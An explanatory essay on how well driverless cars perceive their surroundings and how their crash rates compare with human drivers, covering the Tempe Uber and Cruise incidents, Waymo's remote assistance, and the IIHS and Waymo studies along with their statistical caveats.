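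Models that answer in words seem to be worse at judging their own errors. In 2024, Tobias Groot and Matias Valdenegro-Toro asked GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, both now old models, how confident they were in their answers about difficult pictures, and both were usually overconfident. Companies rarely publish such measurements for the perception systems in their cars, so outsiders can't tell how well these systems judge their own errors.

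People are fairly good at judging the accuracy of their own simple visual decisions, since they tend to be right more often when they feel more confident. They are much worse at noticing that they have missed something. In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes in a film of a ball game, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Someone who hasn't seen the gorilla feels no doubt about it. Night driving is similar. Herschel Leibowitz and Alfred Owens argued in 1977 that darkness impairs the ability to recognize objects much more than the ability to steer, so drivers feel in control and don't slow down enough.

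When a car can't see well, slowing down makes up for much of the loss. Suppose it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If it can reliably detect a pedestrian at 30 metres, it can stop in time from about 39 miles an hour. If rain halves that distance, it has to slow to about 25.

Handing over to a person works only if the person is ready. In Tempe, the operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact, and the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It called her inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works. Because the software's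 reliability made her less attentive, she and the software were poor backups for each other.

Waymo's cars have no driver to take over, but they can request help from a person at a remote centre in unusual situations. This help can fail when many cars need it at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, most Waymo cars that met an unlit traffic light got through, but so many requested confirmation that the requests piled up and cars blocked junctions while they waited.

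Even a cautious action depends on perception. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, which is usually the safe response, and dragged her about 20 feet.

### What happens on the road

Failures of perception also cause many crashes by human drivers. In a US government survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007, investigators looked for the last event in the chain that led to each crash. They attributed it to the driver in about 94% of crashes, and about 41% of those involved recognition errors. Most recognition errors were failures of attention, such as looking at a phone or not checking a junction. Illusions and poor eyesight accounted for far fewer.

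Machines don't get drunk or bored, so they could crash less often than people even if they made more mistakes about what they saw. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read each description and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06.

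In the table, a ratio of 1 means that Waymo's cars had as many crashes per mile as human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Ran into the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
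| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Waymo's cars were clearly better than human drivers at avoiding the vehicle in front. There was too little evidence to draw a conclusion about pedestrians and cyclists, who are harder to detect and predict. The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

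Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Accounting only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, the true reduction would be between about 79% and 85%. Waymo also reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with about 93 and about 65 for human drivers. These larger numbers fill much of the gap in the institute's study, but they come from the company that makes the cars.

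### How far can these comparisons be trusted?

Driverless-car companies have to report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, so Waymo can't simply leave out the bad ones. Reporting mileage is voluntary, and Teoh and colleagues had to get their mileage figures from Waymo, so their study is only partly independent. Other companies release little or no mileage data, so neither analysis covers their cars.

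The result also depends on how researchers count human crashes. People don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Teoh and colleagues didn't adjust the human rate, but they had to judge which of Waymo's crashes people would have reported. They included the doubtful cases, which raised Waymo's crash rate.

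Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain the whole difference, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated, and its airbags inflate even when the car is empty.

Both comparisons leave out motorways, and Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but neither comparison can fully match driving conditions. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, and its main cities get little snow, so the figures don't show how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter.

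Waymo's cars had 64 ordinary crashes in 50 million miles. At the human rate they would have had about 203, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that a few dozen Waymo crashes are too few to compare with millions of human ones. This is mistaken for ordinary crashes, because 64 crashes are enough to show a difference this large, and the millions of human crashes only make the human rate more precise.

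The objection is much stronger for deaths. In the institute's data, human drivers had a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison and doesn't report deaths separately. It reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, with about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be between about 85% and 99%.

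Millions of safe miles are also weak evidence about an error that many cars could make at once. A crash rate treats crashes as separate events, but a faulty update or an unfamiliar situation could affect a whole fleet in one day. Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software, so most of the miles are only indirect evidence about the latest one.

### Are automated cars worse at dusk?

Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding reported a less favourable result in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024). They compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Automated vehicles were generally less likely than human-driven ones to crash in similar situations, but they were 5.25 times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely to crash during turns. Courthouse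 News reported that 11% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened in rain, compared with 5% of the human drivers'.

The dusk figure doesn't show that automated cars are five times as dangerous at that hour, although news reports often repeat it as if it did. A study that starts from crashes can't establish this without data on how far each kind of vehicle drove in each condition, and Abdel-Aty and Ding themselves describe the number of crashes per distance travelled as crucial. Suppose an automated car has 90% fewer crashes than a human driver in daylight and 60% fewer at dusk. Its ratio of dusk crashes to daylight crashes will then be four times the human driver's, although it is safer at both times. The result could still mean that changing light is harder for automated cars than full daylight.

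The data also cover only 2016 to 2022, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Autonomous cars are safer in some conditions*, so they end before Waymo drove most of its miles. In the newer study by Teoh and colleagues, 3% of Waymo's crashes happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human drivers' crashes, but that 3% is only two crashes.

Waymo had 41% of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn against reading this as a difference in risk, because they had no data on miles driven at night. As a rough check, Waymo had about half as many crashes in the dark as human drivers per mile driven, counting both day and night miles. Its crash rate in the dark could be higher than theirs only if the share of its miles driven in the dark were less than half of theirs, which seems unlikely for a taxi service that runs through the night.

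### Trust and excuses

A machine can misperceive things and still be trusted to act. Any perceiver that has to guess will sometimes be wrong, including a human driver. Waymo's cars no doubt misperceive things every day, but they still crash less often than human drivers on the roads where the cars have driven most. Distrust is reasonable, however, when nobody has measured how a machine's errors affect its actions, as with a new kind of car or a familiar one in snow.

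Others use human error as an excuse for machines. Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, makes a moderate version of this argument in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complaining that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while "quietly accepting" the human record. He is right that banning imperfect driverless cars could lead to more deaths if people drove themselves instead and crashed more often. However, human error doesn't excuse a mistake that the designers could have prevented. Uber's sensors detected the woman in Tempe more than five seconds before impact, but Uber had chosen a design that discarded her earlier positions and delayed braking.

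The average human driver is also a modest standard. As Teoh and colleagues point out, the human crash rate includes crashes by people who drive drunk, distracted or aggressively. If sober, attentive drivers crashed a third as often as the average, Waymo's cars would only match them. Waymo compares its software with an unimpaired, attentive driver in simulations, but it can't make that comparison with real crash rates because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.
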